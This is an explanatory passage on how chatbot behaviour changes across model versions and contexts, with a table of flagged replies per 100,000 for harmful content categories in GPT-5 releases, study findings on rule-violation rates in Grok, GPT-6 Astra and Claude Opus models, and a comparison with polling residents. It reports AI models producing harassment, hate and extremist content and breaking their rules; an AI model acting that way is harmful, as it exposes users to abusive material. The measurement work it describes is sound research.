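Past behaviour is still a useful guide. The forecasts by Williams and colleagues were typically close enough to be useful, and assuming that a new model would keep the old one's rates worked about as well overall. Their figures for forbidden content in four successive models, in flagged replies per 100,000, show both stability and change.

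| Kind of content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

The rate for self-harm barely moved, while the rate for hate tripled, halved and then doubled. A single user would hardly notice the latest rise, but it would add about 200,000 cases in every billion replies a company sends.

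Differences between models can also carry over from one context to another. Huang and colleagues found that Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra broke their rules least often, both in replies to opening messages and in the longer conversations. Models told to be sarcastic or cold drifted back towards their usual manner, which also suggests that each has a default that instructions only partly override.

A company's name is a less reliable guide to how its models behave. Huang and colleagues chose opening messages that tend to provoke violations. On these messages, three Claude Opus models released between February and September 2026 had similar violation rates, between 28.6% and 30.8%, while Grok's rate fell from 67.3% to 13.8% in 19 months. Someone who formed an opinion of Grok in early 2025 and kept it would have been badly wrong about this kind of behaviour by autumn 2026.

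People are not a fixed population either. A resident may tell a neighbour one thing about a bypass and a council official another, and may change her mind after a winter of traffic jams. Pollsters deal with this by keeping the wording constant and repeating the poll. Chatbots therefore differ from people partly in degree, but they can change more suddenly than a friend usually does, because a company can alter a chatbot's character overnight by editing a line of text that nobody outside the company can see.

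In one respect, a model is easier to study than a town, because a resident who is asked the same question twice remembers the first interview. Researchers with access to a fixed version of a model can send it the same message 10,000 times, each in a new conversation, then change one part of the context and send it 10,000 times more. A user in a chat window can also repeat a question, but she usually can't keep the version, settings and hidden instructions the same.
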